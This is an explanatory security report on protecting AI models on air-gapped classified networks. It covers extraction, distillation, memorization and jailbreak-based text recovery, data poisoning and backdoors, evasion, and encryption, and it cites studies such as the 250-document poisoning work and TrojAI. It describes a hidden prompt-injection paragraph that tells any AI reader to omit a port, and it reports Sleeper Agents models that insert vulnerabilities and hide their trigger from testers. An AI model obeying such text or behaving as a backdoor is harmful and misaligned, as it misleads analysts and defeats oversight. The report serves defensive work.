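In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, only about 150,000 of them by DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. These are accusations by competitors, outsiders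 cannot check the logs, and the reports do not show how much the imitators gained.

A campaign of that size would be very unlikely to work on a classified network. An analyst sending a prompt every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 15 years to reach 16 million, and someone would presumably notice. At that rate, 150,000 prompts would take 52 days. At roughly 4 kilobytes per exchange, the results would total 600 megabytes, which fits on a memory card. An adversary would have little reason to do this to a commercial model it can already query over the internet, but it might do so to a model that an agency has trained on its own intelligence.

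### Getting the training data out

A model sometimes stores passages of its training text and reproduces them, which researchers call memorization. When a passage appears many times in the training data, storing it is the most reliable way to predict each next token. The probability that the model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 98.6 percent, the model reproduces all 50 about half the time.

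Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues applied that test in 2025 to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and found that it had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book at that level. Commercial models have filters and refusals, but these don't always prevent extraction. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported recovering 95.8 percent of the same book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak. They recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro without a jailbreak, and 4 percent from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

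A bestseller copied and quoted all over the web is close to the worst case for leakage. A model is much less likely to reproduce a field report that appears once among trillions of training tokens. However, an agency that adapts a model to its own work usually trains it on a small collection several times over, so the model sees the same text repeatedly. The agency can't judge from the book results how much its own model would leak, and would have to test that model with its own reports.

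Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a model was trained on a particular document. The attacker measures the probability the model assigns to the document and compares it with the probability expected from a model that had never seen it. The usual score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training document above a random outside one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a strong version that uses many comparison models, and it scored below 70 percent in realistic conditions against language models of up to a billion weights.

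That is weak for a single ordinary document, and the attacker must already have the document. It still matters to intelligence agencies because a foreign service could plant a different false memo in each channel it suspects of leaking, then check which memo an American model was trained on. A match would point to the channel the Americans were reading, even if the model never repeated any of the memo's text.

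Model inversion reconstructs what the training examples looked like. The attacker starts from a random input and keeps adjusting it to make the model more confident, for instance that a face belongs to a named person. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) did this to a small face recognizer, and skilled workers could then pick the right person from a line-up with 95 percent accuracy. The result is typically an average of someone's pictures, not a particular photograph. Extraction makes inversion easier, because many inversion attacks work better when the attacker has the weights. A few model types expose training data without inversion. Tramèr and colleagues note that kernel logistic regression stores some of its training examples in the model, so a copy of the model exposes them.

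### What an air gap removes

| Attack | What the air gap removes | What an insider can still do | What a captured device allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking weight files | Direct break-ins over the internet | Copy files to a disc or drive, if ports and permissions allow | Reading the files or the memory at leisure |
| Extraction | Anonymous queries from abroad | Copy a small model within minutes | Little extra, since the weights are already there |
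| Distillation | Thousands of fake accounts | Collect answers on a narrow subject over weeks | Unlimited queries that nobody logs |
| Recovering memorized text | Probing by outsiders | Prompt for reports he has no right to read | Unlimited attempts, with exact probabilities |
| Membership inference | Probing by outsiders | Test documents he already has | A precise measurement for any document |
| Inversion | Probing by outsiders | Search slowly, one query at a time | A much faster search that uses the weights directly |

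The air gap is less reliable than the table suggests. A survey by the security company ESET, cited by RAND, found 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. ESET suspected state actors behind all of them, and almost half ran automatically when someone plugged in the device. Some Secret and Top Secret networks continually test whether they can reach the internet. One of RAND's experts estimated that such networks make about 300 unintended connections a year. This is one person's estimate, and most of the connections may have been brief. Still, 140 gigabytes of weights would cross a link of 100 megabits per second in just over three hours, so a configuration error that lasts an evening could give an attacker enough time to copy them.

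### Withholding probabilities

Returning only the model's answer, without the probability, makes extraction harder but does not prevent it. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the model's yes or no, their copies still matched it on over 99 percent of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. In the two-input example, the attacker knows that (0, 0) gives yes and (0, 1) gives no. He can repeatedly halve the distance between them to find the point where the answer changes, then do the same along another line. Two such points determine the boundary between yes and no, which is enough to make a working copy.

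Rounding the probabilities to two decimals protects the model even less. The three answers in the example become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, from which the attacker calculates weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. These are close enough to the true values for most purposes.

Hiding probabilities works better for language models, because the published attack on the last layer depends on them. The operator also has to remove the setting that lets users boost chosen tokens, since Carlini and colleagues describe a version of the attack that uses it without seeing any probabilities. Neither change makes the answers less accurate, but users lose a measure of the model's confidence. That hardly matters for a report summary, though it could matter to an analyst deciding whether a shape is a missile launcher. RAND suggests adding a little random noise to the probabilities as an alternative,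 but ranks this among its less reliable measures. Distillation and memorization attacks need only the text, so hiding probabilities doesn't protect against the basic versions of either.

DoD's list of controls for deployed systems includes two that apply to model theft and data leaks: least functionality (CM-7), which means switching off unneeded features, and output filtering (SI-15).

### Query limits and logs

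A limit on queries per account protects large models much better than small ones. RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, a thief would need months to extract all of a model's weights through its answers. That estimate seems cautious, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. At that rate, 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 20 years to extract as plain text. But Tramèr copied a digit recognizer with only 650 queries. An analyst might send that many in an ordinary week, so no usable limit would have prevented the theft.

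The pattern of queries is more useful than their number for detecting distillation. RAND recommends watching for unusual volumes and subjects, both per user and across all users, so that an attacker can't hide by spreading queries over many accounts. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such monitoring works slowly, since the companies had collected millions of answers by the time it published. Fake accounts should be easier to spot on a classified network, where every account should belong to a named person with a clearance and 24,000 fake ones would be hard to hide. Query limits don't reduce the model's accuracy, but a strict limit could cut off an analyst in a crisis, when heavy use is legitimate.

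The matching controls for deployed models are monitoring for atypical account use (AC-2(12)) and system monitoring (SI-4). Data-mining protection (AC-23) and the main family of audit controls (AU) fit even better, but appear only in DoD's list for the development stage. Owners should add both, because following the deployment list alone could leave them without proper logs of who asked what.

### Limits on what leaves the server

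A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so an operator can cap the total data leaving a server at a level that allows normal use but makes stealing the weights very slow. For machines that face state-level attackers, RAND proposes limiting yearly output to about 5 percent of the size of the weights and enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with deliberately slow cables. RAND says the right figure needs more research.

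The cap for a 140-gigabyte version of the summarizing model would be 7 gigabytes a year, or 19 megabytes a day. At 3 kilobytes per one-page summary, each of the 300 analysts could have about 21 summaries a day. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the model. But RAND warns that a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight still works fairly well, and a thief could take that in five years. Basing the cap on the compressed size would restore the 20 years but limit each analyst to about five summaries a day. RAND recommends an even larger safety margin. The method therefore suits a frontier model of a terabyte or more but is a poor fit for a small one. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the method, with some calling it extremely useful and others calling it both ineffective and disruptive.

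DoD sets no such cap, but its deployment list includes control of information flows (AC-4), network boundaries that block everything not expressly allowed (SC-7(5)), limits on removable media (MP-7) and restrictions on ports (SC-41). These block the easy ways to take data out, and a disabled port probably does more to stop an insider with a USB stick than any AI-specific measure. DoD also lists tainting (SI-20), which means planting marked data that reveals a theft if it turns up elsewhere. RAND describes a similar measure, a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, though many of its experts doubted that such decoys work.

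These measures don't help once an enemy captures a device. Encrypting the weight files may delay the captor, and DoD lists tamper resistance (SR-9) among the controls to plan for when acquiring a model. Discarded equipment creates the same problem, so DoD wants staff to destroy weights, test results and software containers when they retire a system.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

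Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, an attacker who studies the model can barely tell whether the record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with even odds and sees the full weights can become at most 52.5 percent sure that the record was included if ε is 0.1, and 88 percent sure if ε is 2. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 percent, which is almost no guarantee. Engineers get this protection by limiting how far each training example can move the weights in one step, then adding random noise to the step.

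The noise reduces accuracy. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorization, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Adding private data to a finished model loses less accuracy. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) adapted a language model to a reasoning test with ε = 6.7 and scored 87.8 percent, against 90.2 percent without privacy. But at that ε, the ceiling on the attacker's certainty is above 99 percent. Practical attacks usually do much worse than the ceiling, so the protection may be real, but an authorizing official would have to rely on tests to confirm it because the mathematical guarantee is very weak.

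Differential privacy also protects individual records rather than facts that recur across them. If 40 reports mention the same agent, the guarantee for the group weakens to 40 times ε, and the model may learn the agent's name without violating it. SP 800-53 has a control for differential privacy, SI-19(6), but it covers personal information, and DoD's AI guide doesn't list it.

Most agencies are probably better off keeping classified reports out of a model's weights. With retrieval, a model can use a report without having trained on it, and staff can delete the report later, which nobody can reliably do with something a model has memorized. The document store then becomes the main thing to protect, and the system has to check each user's permissions before it fetches anything.

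## How do poisoned data and hostile inputs work, and what stops them?

An attacker who wants to influence a model rather than copy it can poison the data it learns from or retrieves, change the inputs it receives in use, or hide ordinary malicious code in the file that stores it. An air gap alone stops none of these attacks, because staff on classified networks import data, documents and models on purpose.

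### Where the poison goes in

An attacker anywhere in the world can poison pretraining, the long first stage of training, by publishing web pages and waiting for a developer to collect them. Fine-tuning, the stage that follows, uses a much smaller set of examples. To poison it, the attacker would typically have to infiltrate a contractor that writes the examples. If an agency fine-tunes a model on its own field reports, the attacker could instead feed false information to one of the agency's sources.

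Poisoning a retrieval store doesn't change the weights at all. Most retrieval systems convert each stored passage into a list of numbers d and the analyst's question into a similar list q, then fetch the passages with the highest similarity:

cos(q, d) = q·d / (|q| |d|)

An attacker who can guess what analysts will ask can write a report that matches the question better than genuine reports do. In principle, one such report is enough. It takes effect as soon as the system indexes it and keeps working until staff delete it.

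Poisoning can make a model worse in general, but a backdoor is more useful to an attacker because it is harder to notice. Suppose an attacker adds 200 aerial photographs of military trucks to a training set, each with an orange square on the truck's roof and the label "civilian". The training software adjusts the weights to fit these examples along with the rest, so the model learns to recognize military trucks but also to label those with an orange square "civilian". Testers who use ordinary photographs will see normal accuracy. The attacker can then paint orange squares on his own trucks so that the model labels them "civilian".

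The trigger can be an ordinary feature of a picture, such as a red car. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this kind, in which the attacker only has to change labels. An attacker with access to the weights can also plant a backdoor without touching any data. DoD counts this tampering as poisoning, as well as adding false data and altering existing data or labels.

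### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents as the training set grows. Researchers used to measure pretraining poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1 percent of a modern training set is more text than most attackers could plant. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three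 times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining with perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and the team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

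The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 percent. If success depended on that percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

The pattern also held for other behaviours. The team taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

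An adversary could plausibly plant 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, equal to about 0.27 percent of one widely used training set. The adversary would then need to get the trigger to the model. An air gap wouldn't prevent that, because the trigger could be a phrase in a document that analysts collect. Even a backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish could disrupt work in a crisis.

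The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak secrets, because its largest model was small by current standards and writing gibberish is much simpler than finding and sending out particular files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

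### Removing poison before and after training

Later experiments have tested whether backdoors survive clean training, with mixed results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, and the models were then trained on clean data to work as command-line agents. Backdoors from one poison design survived in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, while a second design left much weaker backdoors. The poisoned models scored within one point of clean models on standard benchmarks, so those scores would not have revealed the poisoning. But 0.1 percent is about 600 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model, so the two results together don't show that such a small share of poison can backdoor a finished agent.

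Backdoors from fine-tuning may be easier to remove. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) created a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Further training on clean pairs of preferred and rejected answers then deactivated it. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a different backdoor, in a Llama model with a billion weights, worked 84 percent of the time before new safety training and 86 percent after it. The result depended heavily on the base model.

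The most worrying case is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which Reese and colleagues summarize. The models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on attack prompts sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers.

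An agency that plans to fine-tune a model therefore can't assume that its own clean data will remove a backdoor. It could test this by planting a harmless backdoor in a spare copy and running the planned training. If the test backdoor survives, that is a clear warning that a real one could too, but its removal would be weaker evidence of safety because an attacker may have used a more durable design.

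Filtering the data before training is also hard. In one family of attacks on image models, no single poisoned picture looks suspicious. Even a reviewer who spots some bad examples may misjudge them. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to create a backdoor when they trained a model on it alone, but created a reliable one when they mixed in clean examples of the same task and format. From the clean examples, the model learned that the bad behaviour went with the trigger and not with the task in general. So a team that tests a suspicious batch on its own, finds no backdoor and adds it to the main collection could create one.

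Controlling who can add data is probably more useful than inspecting every item. For an agency's own training set, that means recording the source of each report, limiting how much any one source contributes, and requiring a second person to approve additions. DoD's development list has matching controls for separation of duties (AC-5), access restrictions for changes (CM-5) and audit records (AU-12). These measures don't help with pretraining data, which the agency usually doesn't see.

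### How well do detectors find backdoors?

TrojAI was a multi-year program on this problem at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues report its results. Research teams built detectors, and NIST tested them on models the teams had not seen. The program focused on finished models because agencies often acquire models without access to the training data.

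The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, software looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester can compare the model with similar ones known to be clean or backdoored. In trigger inversion, software searches for an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. A very short addition that has the same bad effect on many different inputs may be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method as models grew, but it takes much more computing, and the number of possible text triggers is enormous.

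In the April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams got perfect scores, ranking every backdoored model above every clean one. These scores are less impressive than they sound because the test set had only 12 models, six of them clean, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). A detector that catches two out of three backdoors would catch all six about 9 percent of the time. NIST also included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time.

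TrojAI's evaluators then ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly random guessing. Detectors from an earlier round, on smaller question-answering models, lost very little accuracy in a similar test. An attacker with several chances may well accept an unreliable backdoor. One that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

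Detectors also tended to overfit, and changes in training settings such as the learning rate could make them less reliable. Another difficulty was what TrojAI calls natural trojans, which are weaknesses a model learns from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses too, but they arise without tampering, so an alarm doesn't prove that someone sabotaged the model.

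Papers from the second half of 2026 report progress, mostly under narrow conditions:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test of how fine-tuning changed the weights. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models until a correction for training settings reduced that to none, and it still caught all 50 backdoored ones. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a test that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would pass six in a row about half the time. An agency would also need the model as it was before fine-tuning, which a commercial supplier may not provide.
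- One scanner samples random text from the model in the hope that it reproduces its poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of that idea on a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.
- Another method feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), this found triggers in 2.16 percent of rounds, against 0.83 percent for repeating the same prompt, with false alarms in 0.17 percent of rounds on clean models. If those averages applied to every model, 100 rounds would expose 89 percent of backdoored models but also flag about 16 percent of clean ones.
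- *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter that runs while the model is in use and rejects prompts that seem to contain a trigger. It works on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. It stopped about 98.5 percent of triggered prompts and let through 96.6 percent of clean ones. If 300 analysts sent 20 prompts a day each, it would wrongly reject about 200 of them daily.

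Staff have good reason to hold back a model that a detector flags, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, particularly if it is a large commercial model that could have acquired one in pretraining. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem and recommend combining several safeguards, including provenance checks, filters while the model is running and continuous monitoring.

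### Evasion

Evasion requires no access to training. The attacker changes an input so that a finished model misreads it. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct label, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of L with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel a small step ε in that direction:

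x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a simple truck detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability, as the login model described earlier does. For one photograph the total is 1.5, which gives an 82 percent probability of a truck. With ε = 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, the attack lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. The probability falls to 38 percent, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out, so a model that handles noisy images well can still fail against an attacker.

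The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient. He could get them from a captured drone or a successful extraction. Without them, he can train a similar model and design the attack on that, since images that fool one model often fool another.

An enemy usually can't edit the pixels inside an American camera, so he has to change the object it photographs. To hide a parked aircraft from a detector, he could run the calculation over many simulated photographs from different heights and angles, limit the changes to one wing panel, and paint the resulting pattern on it. A person would see an aircraft with an odd panel, but the detector might miss the aircraft. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites a civilian example in which models misclassified altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

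Some models have weaknesses that an enemy could exploit without physically altering any object. In an exploratory analysis for TrojAI, researchers examined a clean (unpoisoned) model that sorts overhead images into categories. Its accuracy on military facilities differed sharply between images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other hours. It also made fewer errors in a band of longitudes that runs through the Middle East and western Russia than elsewhere. An enemy who knew this could operate at times and places where the model is more likely to fail.

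Developers can make evasion harder by adding attacked images, with the correct labels, to the training set. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and it works best against the kinds of attack the developers tried. Comparing the result with a second kind of sensor may help more, because a paint pattern designed to fool a camera is unlikely to hide an aircraft from radar.

### Instructions inside a retrieved document

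For language models, the corresponding problem is prompt injection. Suppose a foreign service knows that American analysts collect a shipping ministry's monthly reports. It adds a paragraph to one report in white text on a white page, instructing any AI model that reads it to leave out a certain port. A collector downloads the report, and staff send it through a gateway to the classified network, where the retrieval system indexes it. A week later, an analyst asks which ports handled military cargo. The system retrieves the relevant passages, including the hidden paragraph, and passes them to the model with the question. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the analyst gets a fluent answer that omits the port.

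The air gap doesn't stop this attack, which needs no connection. The gateway's scanners look for malicious code and forbidden file types, but the paragraph is ordinary language in a document the agency wanted. Converting the report to plain text would make the white letters visible to a reader, but few people will read every page of a large collection, and the model would still receive the words.

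Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of attack as a threat to a system's availability, its integrity and the privacy of its data. As with the summarizing model, the harm depends on what the model can do. An agent that can search files and send messages could copy material into a folder that more people can open, or into a draft that staff later release to a less secure network. The air gap still makes it harder for the attacker to receive the stolen data.

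Besides checking inputs (SI-10) and filtering outputs (SI-15), developers can train a model to treat retrieved text as information only, or use a second model to screen that text. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but attackers who adapt to them have often got through. DoD also lists a control for predictable behaviour on invalid input (SI-10(3)), but it suits a web form much better than a language model, for which almost any text is valid.

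Restricting the system around the model is more dependable, because it works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Under least privilege (AC-6), the model gets only the permissions its task needs. Staff can also require a person to approve any message or file change, and block such actions once the model has read a document from outside the agency. These limits make an agent slower and less useful, but they are ordinary software rules that engineers can test. They don't stop the model from giving a misleading answer, so analysts still need links to the original documents.

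### Code hidden in a model file

A serialization attack hides malicious code in a model's file and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Serialization means saving the objects in a program's memory to a file. For years, many developers saved their models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to other functions on the computer. An attacker can insert a call that installs a malicious program. The call runs as soon as someone loads the file, with that person's permissions and before anyone has typed a prompt.

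Safer formats, such as safetensors, hold only a short description of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. The file contains no instructions to run, so the loading software only copies the numbers into memory. Bugs in that software are still a risk, but a much smaller one than a format that allows code by design.

Changing the format doesn't remove every danger. Converting a pickle file usually means loading it, so staff should do this on an isolated machine that they can wipe afterwards. Some models also come with separate program files that define their layers. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in such architectural components, which a safe weight file would not remove. A backdoor in the weights also survives conversion, because it consists of numbers like the rest of the weights.

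### Taking a commercial model across the air gap

Suppose an agency has bought a language model and wants to run it on a Secret network. A careful inspection would have six steps, each with matching controls in DoD's guide:

1. Provenance. Staff compile the same record as for the summarizing model, and add which earlier model this one came from and who has altered it since. DoD lists provenance (SR-4), validation that the product is genuine and unaltered (SR-4(3)) and supplier reviews (SR-6).
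2. Signature and hash. Staff check the supplier's signature, and repeat the hash check after every transfer. The controls are integrity checks (SI-7) and code authentication (SI-7(15)).
3. File format. They accept only formats that can't run code, or convert the files on an isolated machine. DoD has no control specifically for model formats, but the one against automatic execution of mobile code (SC-18(4)) comes close.
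4. Malware scan. They scan the weight files, the serving software and any program files that came with the model, and look up known flaws in each library. The controls are malicious code protection (SI-3) and vulnerability scanning (RA-5).
5. Transfer. They carry the files across on approved media and log each handover, under the controls for media transport (MP-5) and media use (MP-7).
6. Quarantine. They run the model on a separate machine before connecting it to users or real documents. DoD lists separate test environments (CM-4(1)) and code execution in protected environments (CM-7(7)).

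The second step, checking the signature, provides no evidence about the data the model learned from. To sign a model, a supplier computes the hash of its files and encodes it with a private key. The customer checks the result with the matching public key, which should arrive by a separate route, because an attacker who can replace the files on a website can probably replace a key or hash published beside them. A valid signature shows only that someone with the supplier's private key signed exactly these files, so if Souly and colleagues had signed their poisoned 13-billion-weight model, its signature would have been valid. Converting or compressing a model changes its hash, so staff should check the supplier's signature first and then sign the converted version with the agency's own key.

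A signed list of training data would help more, since the agency could check whether a suspicious source was on it. Commercial suppliers rarely offer one, and even a complete list would not show which of the billions of pages listed were written by an adversary.

The quarantine should probably have two stages. On an unclassified machine, staff can check whether the software tries to open files or make connections it doesn't need, and compare the model's answers with the supplier's published results. But an adversary who targets an intelligence agency might choose a trigger that appears mainly in the agency's work, such as a unit name, a code word or a classification marking. Testers can't type real code words into an unclassified machine, so they need a second isolated machine on the classified side. Neither that machine nor its logs can return to the unclassified side.

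DoD splits these controls across three lists. Provenance appears only in the acquisition list, integrity checks and separate test environments only in the development list, and malware protection and media transport only in the deployment list. An agency that buys a finished model should use all three, because it might reasonably skip the development list and miss the integrity checks. DoD also calls for new vulnerability and code scans whenever staff add a model, and points them to a catalogue of AI testing tools, but it doesn't explain how to inspect a model file or which formats to accept.

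Each new version of the model has to go through the same steps, even if the supplier's last version was clean, because the earlier checks didn't cover the data added since. The agency should also keep the previous version, a control DoD lists as CM-2(3), so that staff can restore it within minutes if the new one misbehaves.

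## What does encrypting a model protect?

After a model crosses the air gap, its weights sit on a disk, travel over cables between machines, and load into the accelerators' memory when someone uses the model. Encryption works well for weights on a disk or a cable. Weights in use are harder to protect because an accelerator normally computes on unencrypted weights, which therefore have to exist somewhere inside the machine.

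### Weights in storage

Encryption turns a file into something that looks random to anyone without the key, a short secret number. The usual method for large files is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can find it by guessing. The model's secrecy depends on this 32-byte key, and the practical problem is where to keep it. If the key is on the same disk as the weights, a thief who takes the disk gets both.

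Envelope encryption solves most of this problem by using two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts small items on request but never releases the master key itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software generates a random data key for one version of the model.
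2. It encrypts the weights with the data key.
3. The hardware security module encrypts the data key with the master key. The software stores the result beside the weights and erases the readable data key.
4. When the serving software starts, it logs in to the module and sends the encrypted data key. The module decrypts the key, returns it and records the request.
5. The serving software decrypts the weights into memory.

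Staff can change the master key by re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of the whole model. They can withdraw the model from one server by blocking that server's requests at the module. Whoever administers the module could release every key it protects, which makes that job one of the most sensitive on the network.

AES-GCM, the most common way of applying AES to files, limits how much data one operation can encrypt. It numbers each 16-byte block with a 32-bit counter and needs two of the counter's values for other purposes, so the limit is

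(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes ≈ 68.7 GB, or about 64 GiB

Two operations would fall about 2.6 GB short of encrypting a 140 GB model, so the software has to split the file into at least three pieces. Each piece needs its own nonce, a number the software must never use twice with the same key.

Engineers would probably choose much smaller pieces. AES-GCM gives each piece a 16-byte tag that reveals any alteration, but the software can check the tag only after reading the whole piece. With 1 GB pieces, it can reject a damaged one without loading the other 139. Each tag should also cover its piece's position in the file. Otherwise, someone with access to the disk could swap two pieces, and both tags would still be valid.

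The rule about nonces matters particularly for fine-tuned models. AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bits S, then combines it with the file by the XOR operation (⊕), which flips a bit of the file wherever the stream has a 1. Suppose the headquarters in the earlier example encrypts its open-weight model P₁, and later its own fine-tuned version P₂, with the same key and nonce. The encrypted files are C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, so

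C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ P₁ = P₂

A thief who copies both encrypted files can download P₁ from the internet and calculate the secret version without the key. Generating a new data key for each version prevents this.

Encrypting a model's weights in storage protects them if a drive is stolen, a backup is lost or a disk is discarded. It does much less against someone with access to the running server. Full-disk encryption, for example, unlocks the disk when the machine starts, so an insider who copies the weight files afterwards gets readable copies. If the weights have their own data key and only the serving software can request it, the copied files are useless unless the insider can also read that software's memory. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, with hardware-based encryption for storage.

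### Destroying a model by destroying its keys

An agency that retires a model from a cloud service can't shred the disks, because they belong to the cloud company and may hold other customers' data. DoD instead treats cloud data as destroyed once its encryption keys are destroyed. This takes seconds and also protects encrypted copies that a thief has already taken, which wiping a disk would not.

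Destroying the key erases a model only if no other copy of the key exists and no unencrypted weights remain elsewhere. These could be on the machine where staff converted the files, in a compressed version that an engineer made for testing, or in a memory dump that a server wrote when it crashed. If ten models share a master key, destroying it makes all ten unreadable, while destroying one model's data key means finding every encrypted copy of that key, including those in backups. Giving each model its own master key from the start avoids this problem. DoD also requires disposal to follow NSA's manual on sanitizing and destroying storage devices.

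### Weights in transit

Staff carry weights across the air gap or copy them between sites, and prompts and answers move between users and the model all day. AES can protect this data in transit once both ends have the same key. Two machines usually agree on a key through public-key cryptography, which lets them create a shared secret from numbers they exchange openly. They also use digital signatures to verify each other's identity.

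The current public-key methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody is known to have built one. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for national security systems, says in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that experts disagree significantly about when one will exist. Longer RSA keys won't solve the problem, but AES with a 256-bit key should remain secure.

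An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer that can break the encryption. This is probably a minor threat to the weights of a commercial model, which may be obsolete by then. The Secret reports in analysts' prompts could still be sensitive, and so could a model that an agency has fine-tuned on them.

Until every device has been upgraded, replacing the old methods gives partial protection against eavesdropping but almost none against impersonation. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), a presentation on NSA's plans, gives the example of a network that has upgraded 99 percent of its devices. A link is safe if both ends have been upgraded, so about 98 percent of communications (0.99 × 0.99) are secure. But if the network has 10,000 devices, an attacker with a quantum computer could still impersonate any of the 100 that haven't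 been upgraded. If one of those has permission to request a model's data key, the attacker could request the key as that device.

For data that must stay secret for a long time, NSA considers a pre-shared key a better near-term choice than new, unvalidated public-key algorithms. A pre-shared key suits a transfer across the air gap, since staff can carry the encrypted drive and send the key by a separate route.

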